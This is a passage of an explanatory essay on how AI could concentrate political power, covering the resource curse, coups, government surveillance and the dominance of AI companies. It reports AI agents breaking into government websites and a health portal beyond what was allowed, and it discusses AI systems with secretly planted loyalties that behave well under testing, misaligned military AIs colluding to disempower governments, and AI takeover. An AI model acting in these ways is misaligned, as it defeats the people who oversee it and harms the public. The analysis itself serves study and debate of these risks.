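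It is less certain that oil causes autocracy. Countries with bad governments often fail to build other industries, which leaves them reliant on oil, so autocracy could come before the reliance on oil. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem by comparing countries with their own past, in some cases as far back as 1800. They found no general tendency for growing resource income to make a country less democratic, and some of their tests suggested the opposite.

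Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy only in the 1970s. Until then foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil, but in that decade governments nationalised the industry and collected the profit themselves. A comparison that goes back to 1800 would mix the harmful period with a much longer harmless one. If they are right, oil weakens democracy when it gives the government an income of its own, and AI wealth would be most dangerous in the hands of a state that owned the AI companies or taxed them heavily.

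Norway avoided the problem. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and the country remains one of the most democratic in the world. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden points out that before Norway found oil, it had a stable democracy, a capable civil service with little corruption, and a critical press. In 2019, Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most of the countries they studied became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not.

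Norway's history shows that a democracy can handle a large income from oil. This should somewhat reassure established democracies, which would also receive AI wealth with their institutions already in place. But Norway's government never stopped needing its people. Most of its revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still teach the country's children and serve in its army, so its history can't show what would happen if a government hardly needed anyone's work.

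Individual countries are weak evidence. Drago and Laine also cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, where about 73.5% of people live on less than $2.15 a day despite minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion. But those minerals are still in the ground and have brought in no money yet, and the country has suffered long wars. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the contrast to prove much. The same reader found the wider scenario implausible because it seems to assume that AI will become able to do every job and then stop improving before it becomes dangerous in other ways.

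### Could people own the machines instead?

Without wages, people could still get income from shares in AI companies or from payments funded by taxes on AI. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and distributing the income from it. In the tax example, income from capital after automation is 240, four times what people earn from work. If everyone owned an equal share of the capital, most families would be much richer than before.

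Shares could also preserve some influence, since they usually carry votes. But unlike a worker, a shareholder can't withhold something the company needs. If she sells her shares in protest, the data centre keeps running for the new owner. Share ownership is also very unequal. James Knightley, chief international economist at the bank ING, told S&P Global that the rewards of growth increasingly go to corporate profits and to high-income households that own stocks. Most people would therefore need the state to give them a share, such as through the one-off endowments that Davidson proposed.

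The main difficulty with redistribution is that making it large enough to replace wages requires political power. Thompson and colleagues warn that the wealth gap between workers and the owners of AI could give the shareholders of AGI firms overwhelming political power. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a world in which AGI concentrates the economy so radically that democratic institutions break. Carvalho treats this as an unlikely extreme and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. But if it did happen, people would lose the means to demand a share of the wealth when they most depended on it.

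People wouldn't lose their economic leverage all at once. When the labour share had fallen to 40%, most voters would still have jobs and a strong interest in sharing the gains from AI. They could use their influence to secure widespread ownership while they still had that influence. Norway's parliament, for example, created the country's oil fund in 1990, when the government still depended heavily on ordinary taxes.

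Without such ownership, people would depend on payments that a government can cut, as Alaska's did. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut it by about half because of a budget shortfall, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans could still respond by voting, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised larger payments.

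## How rulers come to need fewer people

The governor elected in Alaska in 2018 could take office because state officials and police officers accepted the result. Dictators also depend on officials and police, some of whom may refuse an order, stall or do the work badly. AI systems that could do these jobs would let a ruler govern without them.

### When people refuse

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law to suppress what he called an "anti-state" opposition. *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* (Won, 2025) reports that he ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of parliament. According to Newsday, enough lawmakers got through a military and police blockade within hours to hold a vote, and they unanimously revoked martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the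 quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police officers who carried out their orders only passively.

The national police chief did carry out Yoon's orders, knowing that they were unlawful, and the court also removed him for it. But Yoon needed the cooperation of many people below the police chief, and he didn't get enough of it.

### Why coups depend on expectations

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* that a coup is a coordination game. Each officer wants to do what the others are doing, and so acts on beliefs about what they will do. Singh rejects comparisons to a battle, which the stronger side wins, and to an election, which the more popular side wins. He studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* summarises his argument.

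A simple calculation shows why these beliefs matter so much. Suppose a colonel would gain 1 by joining a coup that succeeds, perhaps through a promotion, and lose 9 by joining one that fails, perhaps through a long prison sentence. If p is the chance of success, he gains by joining only if

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 9, which means p > 0.9

But p depends on how many other colonels join, and they are making the same calculation about him. A coup that every colonel privately favours can therefore fail because none of them expects the others to join. This is why plotters often try to take over radio stations, from which they can tell the whole army that they have already won. It also helps explain why coups are rarely bloody, since officers don't want to sacrifice their soldiers for a losing side.

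In August 1991, all the senior Soviet officers supported a coup, and it still failed. In *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, published by The Strategy Bridge, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz finds the explanation of that case by Singh, the book's author, convincing, but she doubts that controlling information matters as much as he thinks. In 2016, soldiers in Turkey occupied the state broadcaster, CNN Turk and a major newspaper, but their coup failed. Rabinowitz suggests that a government's legitimacy may come first, because plotters can't persuade an army to abandon a government it respects. In both accounts, a coup's outcome depends on what many soldiers decide to do.

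### When AI takes over their work

AI could remove both the need to persuade the people rulers depend on and the chance that they will refuse. Suppose a leader planning to seize power needs twenty military units, and each commander is 90% likely to obey. If the commanders decide independently, the chance that all twenty obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the units are instead commanded by twenty copies of one AI system, each also 90% likely to obey, the copies will probably all respond to the order in the same way, so the chance is close to 90%.

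Real commanders base their decisions partly on what other commanders do. Watching one another takes time and creates doubt, whereas copies of an AI system don't need to trust or wait for one another. Because the copies tend to behave alike, they can also protect people. If the system refuses unlawful orders, as proposals for "law-following" AI intend, every copy is likely to refuse, leaving the leader with no units. The outcome would then depend heavily on how a few engineers had trained one system.

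In *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, the political scientist Steven Feldstein describes AI as a solution to a ruler's loyalty problem, which arises because the people who carry out repression have interests of their own. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a dictator builds an army and police force of totally loyal drones and robots that suppress any uprising.

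In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson and colleagues identify three developments that would make it easier for a small group, or even one person, to seize power. They think such a seizure could happen in established democracies.

The most visible way rulers could come to need fewer people is through AI that is loyal to a single leader. A head of government might automate the police, the army and the ministries with systems that treat the leader's orders as final. This could look like an ordinary chain of command, and the systems might behave well for years. The difference would appear only when the leader gave an order that people in those jobs would have resisted, such as telling the police to keep opposition lawmakers out of parliament.

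AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A system might appear to serve an army or a ministry but secretly serve someone who helped build it. Human conspirators have to recruit others, any of whom might inform on them, but a single developer could plant a loyalty that reaches every organisation using the system. The loyalty could also pass to later systems if AI helps build them. Tests might not reveal it, because a secretly loyal system would have reason to behave well until it could act.

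Exclusive access to very capable AI is dangerous even if the AI has no special loyalty built in. Someone planning to seize power today needs advice from lawyers, strategists, programmers and weapons experts, and some of them would object or warn the public. A few people with sole use of a system that surpassed all these experts could do without their help, and nobody else would have a comparable system to oppose them with. Heads of AI companies could be in this position as easily as heads of state.

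Davidson and colleagues describe AI that is more capable than people at most kinds of work. Until such AI exists, a partly automated army still needs technicians, drivers and guards, who can refuse to cooperate. But a leader who needs 5,000 people instead of 100,000 can choose them more carefully, pay them better and watch them more closely. The danger could therefore grow well before automation is complete.

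### Whether a ruler could trust the machines

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. A government can imprison a disloyal officer, but it can't punish an AI system, so "machine loyalty" isn't loyalty in the human sense. The government would also face many citizens who had lost their jobs to AI and had new reasons to oppose it.

A ruler doesn't need to threaten punishment to control an AI that reliably follows instructions, though, so the argument depends on whether AI will stay hard to align. If it does, an attempted coup could lead to an AI takeover. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of Davidson and colleagues pointed out that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it with that power and can't easily use people to keep it under control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes a further danger from outsiders, who could take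 command of an automated army through a cyberattack, whereas most attacks only destroy the enemy's weapons.

These risks might deter a cautious ruler, but citizens don't regain their influence if a dictator loses control of an army to a hacker or to the AI itself.

### The practical limits on a US president

Elected leaders also depend on people who can stall their orders. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) recalls President Truman's prediction that Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders in the Oval Office "and nothing will happen". Nearly three million people work for the executive branch of the US government, in about 400 agencies. Under the "unitary executive" theory, which the Supreme Court increasingly accepts, the Constitution puts all of them under the president's control. Rozenshtein concludes that the real limit on presidential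 power has always been practical rather than constitutional, because no president can know what all these people are doing, and civil servants can delay an instruction or interpret it narrowly.

He thinks AI could remove this limit. The government could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check every memo and recommendation against the president's likely wishes. Presidents have had time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues. With such a model, a president could in effect have an opinion on every wetlands permit and every rule about organic labels.

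Rozenshtein cites an early step from 2025. The Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body that President Trump created, used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an offer to let them resign. It later asked employees to list what they had done that week and used AI to assess whether their work was essential. Software that can do this could also search for signs of dissent, but sorting emails is much less than controlling what three million people decide.

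He describes four other ways in which AI could expand what a president can do.

| Source of power | What has limited it | How AI could weaken the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | Emergencies were rare and ended | Constant AI-enabled attacks could justify keeping the powers in force |
| Law enforcement | The government had too few people to pursue every offence | Automated systems could detect and pursue nearly all of them |
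| Government messages | More messages needed more staff and money | AI could write a different message for every citizen at almost no cost |
| National security | Congress and the courts had time to ask questions | Secret systems that nobody can explain could act within minutes |

Stricter law enforcement can do harm because legislators set harsh penalties expecting officials to concentrate on serious cases. If an AI system found everyone who had overstayed a visa and issued an order against each of them, it would produce far more punishment than the legislators intended. A leader could also choose where to enforce the rules completely, for example by applying every tax rule to critics.

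Rozenshtein's national security example shows that AI could take decisions away from the president as well. In it, an American AI system detects an intrusion into the electrical grid and disrupts a foreign military's networks within three minutes. The president learns about it at breakfast. The system avoids the delays of her bureaucracy, but it acts before she can decide whether to respond.

He says that today's tools could do all this, or will be able to within a few years. That seems too confident about controlling the whole executive branch, because officials would still have to write accurate memos for the model to check and then carry out the results. A later research agenda in Lawfare includes the hypothesis that executive power will grow at the expense of Congress and the courts unless policy counteracts it.

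### Open seizure and legal erosion

Most of what Rozenshtein describes could happen without a coup. A president could declare an emergency after a cyberattack, keep the surveillance that began during the emergency, and replace its human reviewers with software. Each step could have a legal basis and a sensible purpose. Over several years, the president could gain powers that the public would never have accepted all at once.

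If Singh is right about coordination, replacing officials with software is harder to resist than martial law. When Yoon declared martial law, the whole country learned on one evening that something was wrong, and lawmakers and protesters all knew to go to the parliament building. When a government signs a new contract for reviewing tax records, nobody has a reason to expect that others will resist that day. Objections to changes of this kind have often come from people inside the government, who resigned in public, leaked a document or insisted on a written order. If software does their jobs, they will no longer be there to object.

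Legal erosion is also slower, which gives courts and voters more chances to stop it. AI may reduce those chances if it speeds up each step, or if judges can't understand the systems they are reviewing.

### How governments use AI now

Governments already use AI for surveillance on a large scale. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, report that the world average score for digital repression was 0.12 in 2021, with 86 countries above it. By 2025 the average had risen to 0.16, with 91 countries above it. Scores rose in China and Russia, but also in the United States, Argentina and Italy. Feldstein and Joshi regard AI as a big factor, because it lets security services search messages, bank records, location data and drone footage much faster than people could, and because its falling cost means poorer governments can afford it. But the scores don't isolate the effect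 of AI, since they also cover internet shutdowns, censorship and disinformation, which governments can carry out without it.

Egypt reportedly used an AI system to scan social media and messaging services for 26 kinds of content, including calls for protests, according to Tech Policy Press' *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression*. Privacy International's *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (2026) documents the use of facial recognition at protests, including in Brazil.

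Some governments and their contractors use the same commercial AI assistants as everyone else. In September 2026, Anthropic published a threat report on operations it had disrupted between January and July. According to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), Anthropic found that state-linked organisations, contractors and spyware sellers had used Claude to build and run surveillance, some of it against dissidents living abroad. In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) urge AI companies to do more to detect such uses and notify the victims. All their cases come from Anthropic's report, so the cases are weak evidence of how common the practice is.

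The disruptions also show that an AI company can sometimes refuse, as a soldier or official might. That works only while the company controls access to its model. Rozenshtein points out that Meta couldn't have stopped the US government from using Llama to sort employees' emails, because anyone can download the model and run it.

Democracies have no reliable protection from these uses. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems for surveillance, policing or military use in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found many of the same features that help authoritarian rule in both democracies and autocracies, although they had expected these to differ greatly between political systems. The shared features included police use of data that other departments had collected, gaps in regulation, and human checks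 that users ignored, which are another example of empty approval. Six systems are too few to show how common these features are, and the researchers had to rely on public information about secretive programmes.

Project Maven is the US Defense Department's AI programme for analysing video and other intelligence. Rozenshtein reports that 20 people using it can do work that once required 2,000. This figure covers one kind of analysis and doesn't mean that an army could dismiss 99% of its soldiers. Still, for that task, 1,980 fewer people would know about an improper order and be able to refuse or report it. Rozenshtein also says that the federal government's uses of generative AI increased ninefold in a year, but this is a count of projects, many of which may be trivial.

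### Why watching everyone doesn't ensure control

A government that can watch everyone still has to work out who threatens it. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls this problem the autocrat's "calibration dilemma". If a system labels people as risks on little evidence, the police will harass and anger many harmless people, but if it requires a lot of evidence, it will miss real opponents.

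False alarms are a severe problem because serious opponents are rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of 10 million are organising a banned protest. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 900 organisers and about 100,000 other people. With a stricter standard, it might catch 500 organisers and wrongly flag 10,000 people.

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that better engineering can't remove this dilemma, partly because people adapt by wearing masks and using coded language. But it could become less severe. No police force has enough detectives to investigate 100,000 suspects, while AI might re-examine each one and clear most. Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's "zero COVID" policy. Local officials enforced it rigidly until November 2022, when people across the country protested with blank sheets of paper. The government abandoned most of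 the restrictions on 7 December. This shows that a government with extensive surveillance can misjudge what people will tolerate, but it is only indirect evidence about AI, since much of the anger was about lockdowns that officials, not AI, had imposed and enforced.

### What citizens gain from the same tools

Feldstein and Joshi argue that AI and other digital tools also help people organise and expose abuses, and that autocrats now find it much harder to hide corruption. In Hungary, which had been growing more autocratic, revelations about corruption and new channels outside the state-controlled media helped voters remove a powerful leader. This is important evidence that legal erosion can be reversed. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters with smartphones forced their leaders from office.

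AI seems to have played only a small part in at least one of these cases. *The 2025 Nepalese Gen Z Protests* (2025) describes a movement that began after the government banned 26 social media apps and whose members shared advice through the chat service Discord. The three countries therefore show that people can use technology against governments, but not whether AI helps citizens or rulers more. Activists have begun to use AI too, and Journal of Democracy's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* introduces an essay by Alex Gladstein, who argues that AI agents can help them compete with much larger opponents. A small group that can search thousands of leaked documents in an afternoon may gain more from AI than a ministry that already employs hundreds of analysts.

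Exposing an abuse or filling a square with protesters works by leading voters to choose someone else, officials to stop cooperating, or soldiers to refuse to shoot. In Bangladesh in August 2024, army commanders decided their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, and the prime minister fled the next day. If obedient machines had been enforcing the curfew, the protesters could have organised just as well, but the commanders' decision would not have protected them.

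## How a few company leaders could come to hold decisive power

If only one company could build the AI that ran an army of obedient machines, or the AI that could stop such an army, that company's chief executive would have power over the government as well as the public. ThePrint's *What are Sam Altman's current plans for 'phase 3' of OpenAI?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said in June that they did not want power to be concentrated among developers. Their wishes may matter less than whether anyone could stop them, or their successors, from gaining that power.

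### Why few firms can build the most capable AI

Developers have mostly improved AI by training larger models on more data with more computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign policy institute, points out that if this keeps working, the most capable "frontier" models will stay too expensive for all but a few organisations to build. If someone finds a much cheaper method, many more organisations could build them.

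AI companies are currently raising enormous sums. According to Herbst's *Fourteen to One* (2026), Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, the largest such sale on record. Earlier that year, Altman gave up direct oversight of OpenAI's safety and security teams to focus on raising capital and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale", Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model*. A firm with an excellent model can more easily win customers and investors, whose money then buys the chips to train the next one.

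For an executive to gain decisive power, one company would have to pull well ahead of the rest. Being one of a few rich companies isn't enough, because companies of similar strength can hold one another back. 80,000 Hours also notes that no company earns even 1% of the world's income, which would be more than $1 trillion a year.

### How a lead of a few months could grow

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the past couple of years, and that customers can switch from ChatGPT to Claude fairly easily. She argues that this balance could end if AI greatly speeds up AI research, because a lead of a few months would then mean a much larger lead in ability than it does now.

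Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B when A's AI systems make its research ten times faster. In the next three months, A makes as much progress as it used to make in 30. B spends those months reaching the point where A's research sped up. By the old measure of progress A is now 30 months ahead, although B is still only three months behind on the calendar. In general,

gap in ability = lead in time × speed-up

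If B's research then becomes ten times faster too, the gap stays at 30 months. It grows further if A's research keeps accelerating. If A runs into an obstacle that more research can't overcome, B catches up three months later. So A may have only a short time to turn its lead into a lasting advantage.

The example assumes that B learns nothing from A's success, but rivals hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and imitate each other's products. It also assumes that progress speeds up in proportion to the amount of research work. Many experiments occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so ten times as many AI researchers sharing the same chips might achieve much less than ten times the progress. If progress only doubled in speed, a three-month lead would grow to six months. That would be worth a great deal in sales but would hardly let a company overpower a state. Cotra accepts that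 her argument depends heavily on how suddenly AI improves.

### When everyone else depends on the leader

Cotra expects that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police officers need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already use it to find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them. Auditors may need it to detect fraud that is too fast and subtle for people to follow, and police forces may need drones to protect people from assassination by drone. Eventually every army would rely on AI to defend itself against other armies' AI.

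This gives a supplier little power while buyers can go elsewhere. But if one company were far enough ahead, there might be no other system able to protect people from its AI, and they would have to rely on that same AI for defense, as they would on Claude in Cotra's example.

Organisations could come to depend on the leading company for their income in the same way. Suppose a hospital group would save £40 million a year with the leader's system and £35 million with the next best. The leader could charge at most £5 million more than its rival. If the next best system saved only £5 million, the leader could charge up to £35 million more, and the hospitals would find it very hard to refuse its other terms, such as access to patients' records. A government that collected much of its tax from the company and its customers would also hesitate to shut the company down.

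The company could train the systems it sells to the police and the army to put its chief executive's orders above the ordinary chain of command. This would be an example of the hidden loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe, and Cotra compares it to having foreign double agents run the whole government. Alternatively, the company could keep its best systems to itself. Cotra thinks it plausible that a company with exclusive use of a vast superintelligent workforce could quickly develop weapons that threatened the American armed forces. This seems harder to do unnoticed, because developing weapons takes factories, materials and tests, however good the design.

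The chief executive would lose control too if the systems were misaligned. Companies are likely to train their systems in broadly similar ways, and Cotra warns that the AI systems running the American and Chinese armed forces might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed.

Cotra points out that keeping several companies at the same level, an obvious remedy, is hard to arrange and that a closer race leaves less time to make AI safe. She is more interested in two legal requirements. The first would make companies sell any model they use internally. The second would make them train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing this. An outside body would have to check compliance.

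A reader named Linch replied that governments were much more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or fully. In that case the president's staff might decide whom the systems obey and which models the company releases. This would remove the danger posed by the chief executive but give similar power to a head of government.

### Altman's three endgames

In October 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff about three ways the AI race might end, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. One is an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) says the body would enforce safety rules, audit models before release and run its own checks at every leading laboratory. Altman prefers this plan, and he and two colleagues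 proposed something similar in 2023.

He called another the "Demis plan", after DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. Under it, the main laboratories would merge or pool their research in an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the new institution would supply models to participating countries.

The remaining plan is named after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Under this plan, the first company whose AI can improve itself would use the resulting wealth to deprive every other developer of computing power, or, as Altman put it, to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI. Altman called the plan "terrible" and said he had included it for completeness. 龙 reports in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, a Chinese account of the briefing, that some employees took it as veiled criticism of Anthropic, because Yudkowsky has ties to some of the company's leading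 figures.

The third plan fits Cotra's argument closely. A company that had multiplied its lead would have a few months before its rivals did the same, and destroying or buying up their chips would make the lead permanent. But the CERN plan would also put the most capable AI in one organisation. Whether the plan spread or concentrated power would depend on who could appoint and dismiss the organisation's director.

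Altman also told staff that OpenAI had to decide within a year which plan to promote. The first two plans require large-scale cooperation between companies or governments, and he said that OpenAI must not give ground to competitors in the meantime. Every other leading company can reason the same way, so a race that nobody wants could continue until one company wins.

By the end of November, OpenAI was proposing a more limited kind of cooperation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want laboratories to agree on how far superintelligence should go, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability. This would make it harder for one company to race ahead. But if only the laboratories took part, a handful of executives would set the pace of a technology that affects everyone.

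*AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) proposes a plan that would prevent such a race and spread power much further. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public, and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Several of the same writers had predicted in an earlier scenario that the present race would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

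### How likely is rule by fewer than 25 people?

A writer with the username nonplus estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, if superintelligence arrives this century and researchers solve alignment. The estimate appears in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post of 26 November 2026 for the research group Forethought.

The overall risk of this kind is smaller if either assumption is uncertain. For example, if superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and alignment then has a 50% chance of succeeding, the risk would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23, or about 9%. If alignment fails, the greater danger is that AI systems take power for themselves.

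Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. In one of the two largest, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, leaving its ruler, who already faces few limits at home, without strong opponents abroad. In the other, the head of a democratic government joins forces with a leading AI company. The leader contributes legal authority and command of the armed forces, and the company contributes the AI.

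Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. They are less likely, according to nonplus, mainly because the company would have to get past its own government, which could notice it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The 8% excludes the risk from routes in which a democratic leader works with a company. Company leaders also take part in those, and might end up among the fewer than 25 people in control.

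These figures are rough and have wide ranges. They combine the writer's intuitive estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also intuitive estimates. The model can keep the estimates consistent with one another but can't make them more accurate.

The reason for the 8% is easier to assess than the number. Governments can inspect a company, arrest its managers and cut off the electricity to its data centres, but Cotra argues that they might lose these powers in practice if the police and the army came to depend on the company's AI. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether a government acts before then. It is more likely to do so if it knows what the company has built and can still buy comparable AI elsewhere.

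### Who can overrule the head of a laboratory

Heads of AI companies differ in how much power they have over their firms. Some can choose the directors, while others answer to directors whom other people choose.

| Laboratory | Who can formally overrule its head | Weakness of this check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A board that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has appointed since October 2025 | The two boards began with nearly the same members, including Altman |
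| Anthropic | Its board; under a design from 2023, a trust with no financial stake in the company can choose most of the directors | A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent company, Alphabet | Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half the votes in 2025 |
| Meta's AI laboratory | Meta's board | Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, held about 61% of the votes in 2025, enough to elect the board |
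| xAI, part of SpaceX since February 2026 | SpaceX's board | Elon Musk controls the votes that elect it |

The Bulwark (2026), an American political publication, observed in late October that other SpaceX shareholders cannot outvote Musk, which leaves the company's customers exposed to one owner's whims. One of those customers, the American government, relies on SpaceX to launch astronauts and satellites. It is therefore already in a mild version of the position Cotra fears, although it could in time pay other companies to build rockets.

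A board with full legal power over a chief executive may still be unable to use it, as OpenAI's board found in November 2023. The directors dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him. Almost all employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. In *When a CEO becomes too powerful for the board to control*, Purkayastha asks what a board is for if it can't hold to account a chief executive whom people see as too valuable to lose.

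The episode also shows that Altman's power depended partly on other people. He returned because his staff and a rich investor wanted him back, and the board would probably have won if they had supported it. Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation have not yet faced a similar public dispute under their current arrangements, so nobody knows whether they could do better than the board did.

### How much power experts expect executives to have

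In 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations asked foreign policy experts how they expected AI to change the balance of power by 2035. About 75% thought non-state organisations would gain leverage over governments, and almost 70% expected AI laboratories to gain more political leverage than any other such organisation. Only 5% believed domestic institutions such as courts and regulators were keeping pace with AI. Respondents were particularly worried that AI companies would gain influence over the officials who regulate them.

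Their forecasts are about influence, which is much less than control. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies joined heads of government at the G7 summit in June 2026, which the CFR treats as a sign that power is already shifting. But governments have long consulted the heads of banks and oil companies, and attending a summit doesn't give an executive a vote there.

The experts also disagreed about how many organisations would be able to build frontier AI. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 46% expected two or three, while 54% expected dozens of states and other organisations. Few chose an answer in between. More than 60% thought nationalising a laboratory would concentrate the technology, and 43% thought a binding international treaty would. More than 65% expected a major open-model release to spread the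 technology.

The survey collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June, but only 237 people answered every section. Of those who gave details about themselves, 84% lived in North America and 41% were 65 or older. Only 32% of this oldest group expected frontier AI to stay in a few hands, compared with 57% of those aged 35 to 64, so the overall majority expecting wider access reflects who happened to answer. Only 11% of respondents claimed deep expertise in AI, so the respondents' views are more useful on how governments behave than on how the technology will develop.

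### The White House commitment

On 29 September 2026, around 20 technology executives and investors met President Trump for lunch at the White House and signed what they called a "morally binding" commitment. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), a critical commentary, the commitment encourages each company to adopt internal controls during training and to appoint a team to prevent its AI from breaking into other organisations' systems. Each company should also hire an outside auditor, who reports to an independent committee.

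Zuckerberg explained that this committee is the company's own board. At Meta, the auditor would report to directors whom Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace. No public authority receives the reports. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies would face "consequences" for breaking the agreement, but didn't say what they would be.

Recent events had shown why outsiders might want to see such reports. OpenAI's agents had entered websites belonging to the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator. OpenAI didn't notice the intrusions; researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered them. Another OpenAI agent had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system in June. OpenAI learned of this in August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, through a public mailbox.

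OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would help set rules for reporting incidents and, according to 龙, support independent assessors working inside each company. These assessors would know much more than an outside regulator that saw only what a company chose to publish. But the companies disagree about whether the authority should test models itself, and companies that fund and design their own oversight body may not give it the power to stop them.

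Görgen's conclusion that self-regulation has become state policy fairly described the September agreement, but the government did more in the following weeks. By 20 October, according to The News International, a White House task force under the director of national intelligence had adopted a charter and was working on rules for reporting hacks and AI systems that escape control. Members of Congress have also proposed binding laws. The government could therefore still impose stronger terms than the weak ones the president had accepted.

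### Models that outsiders can't use

Every company uses its new models internally before it sells them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*, Altman told staff in a memo that OpenAI had finished the main stage of training a model codenamed Spud and expected to have a "very strong model" within weeks. The company closed its video app, Sora, partly to free computing power for Spud. Delaying a release by a few weeks for testing gives a company little advantage over everyone else.

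The gap between the models companies hold and those they sell seems to have widened by late 2026. Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than those they sold, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Some were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

Cotra would forbid companies from using a model internally if they refuse to sell it, because exclusive use could give them too much power. But selling a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks could give thousands of criminals access to it. A company could avoid both dangers by neither using nor selling the model, though it would then give up the advantage it had spent billions of dollars to gain. It could also give the model to a few outside bodies, such as government testers and companies that repair widely used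 software. That would reduce the secrecy without making the model available to everyone, but the company would still choose who got it.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that its political systems may not be mature enough to use it. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision.

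Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make AI more capable. Its smaller-scale research continues.

The delay shows how much a chief executive can decide without the public. No law required Anthropic to wait, and the company could end the delay early without giving outsiders a formal say. People who welcome the delay and people who think six weeks is far too short are equally reliant on Amodei's judgement.

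But it also shows how little one company can do while it has close rivals. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040*, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If Anthropic had been far ahead, the same delay might have held back the most dangerous capabilities by nearly six weeks. The forecast depends on a model of how companies affect one another's progress, but it suggests that Amodei could not set the pace of the whole industry at the end of 2026.

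The pause in releases affects power differently from the pause in training. If Anthropic's researchers can use a new model after 14 days while customers wait several months, the company gains a period of exclusive use. The 14-day rule delays any speed-up in Anthropic's research by two weeks and slightly shortens the period of exclusive use, but doesn't eliminate that period.

### What else limits executives

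Competition is the strongest of the other limits while the leading companies stay close together. A chief executive who made outrageous demands would lose customers within weeks. But competition also discourages companies from slowing down, and it offers little protection once a speed-up has turned a lead of months into one of years.

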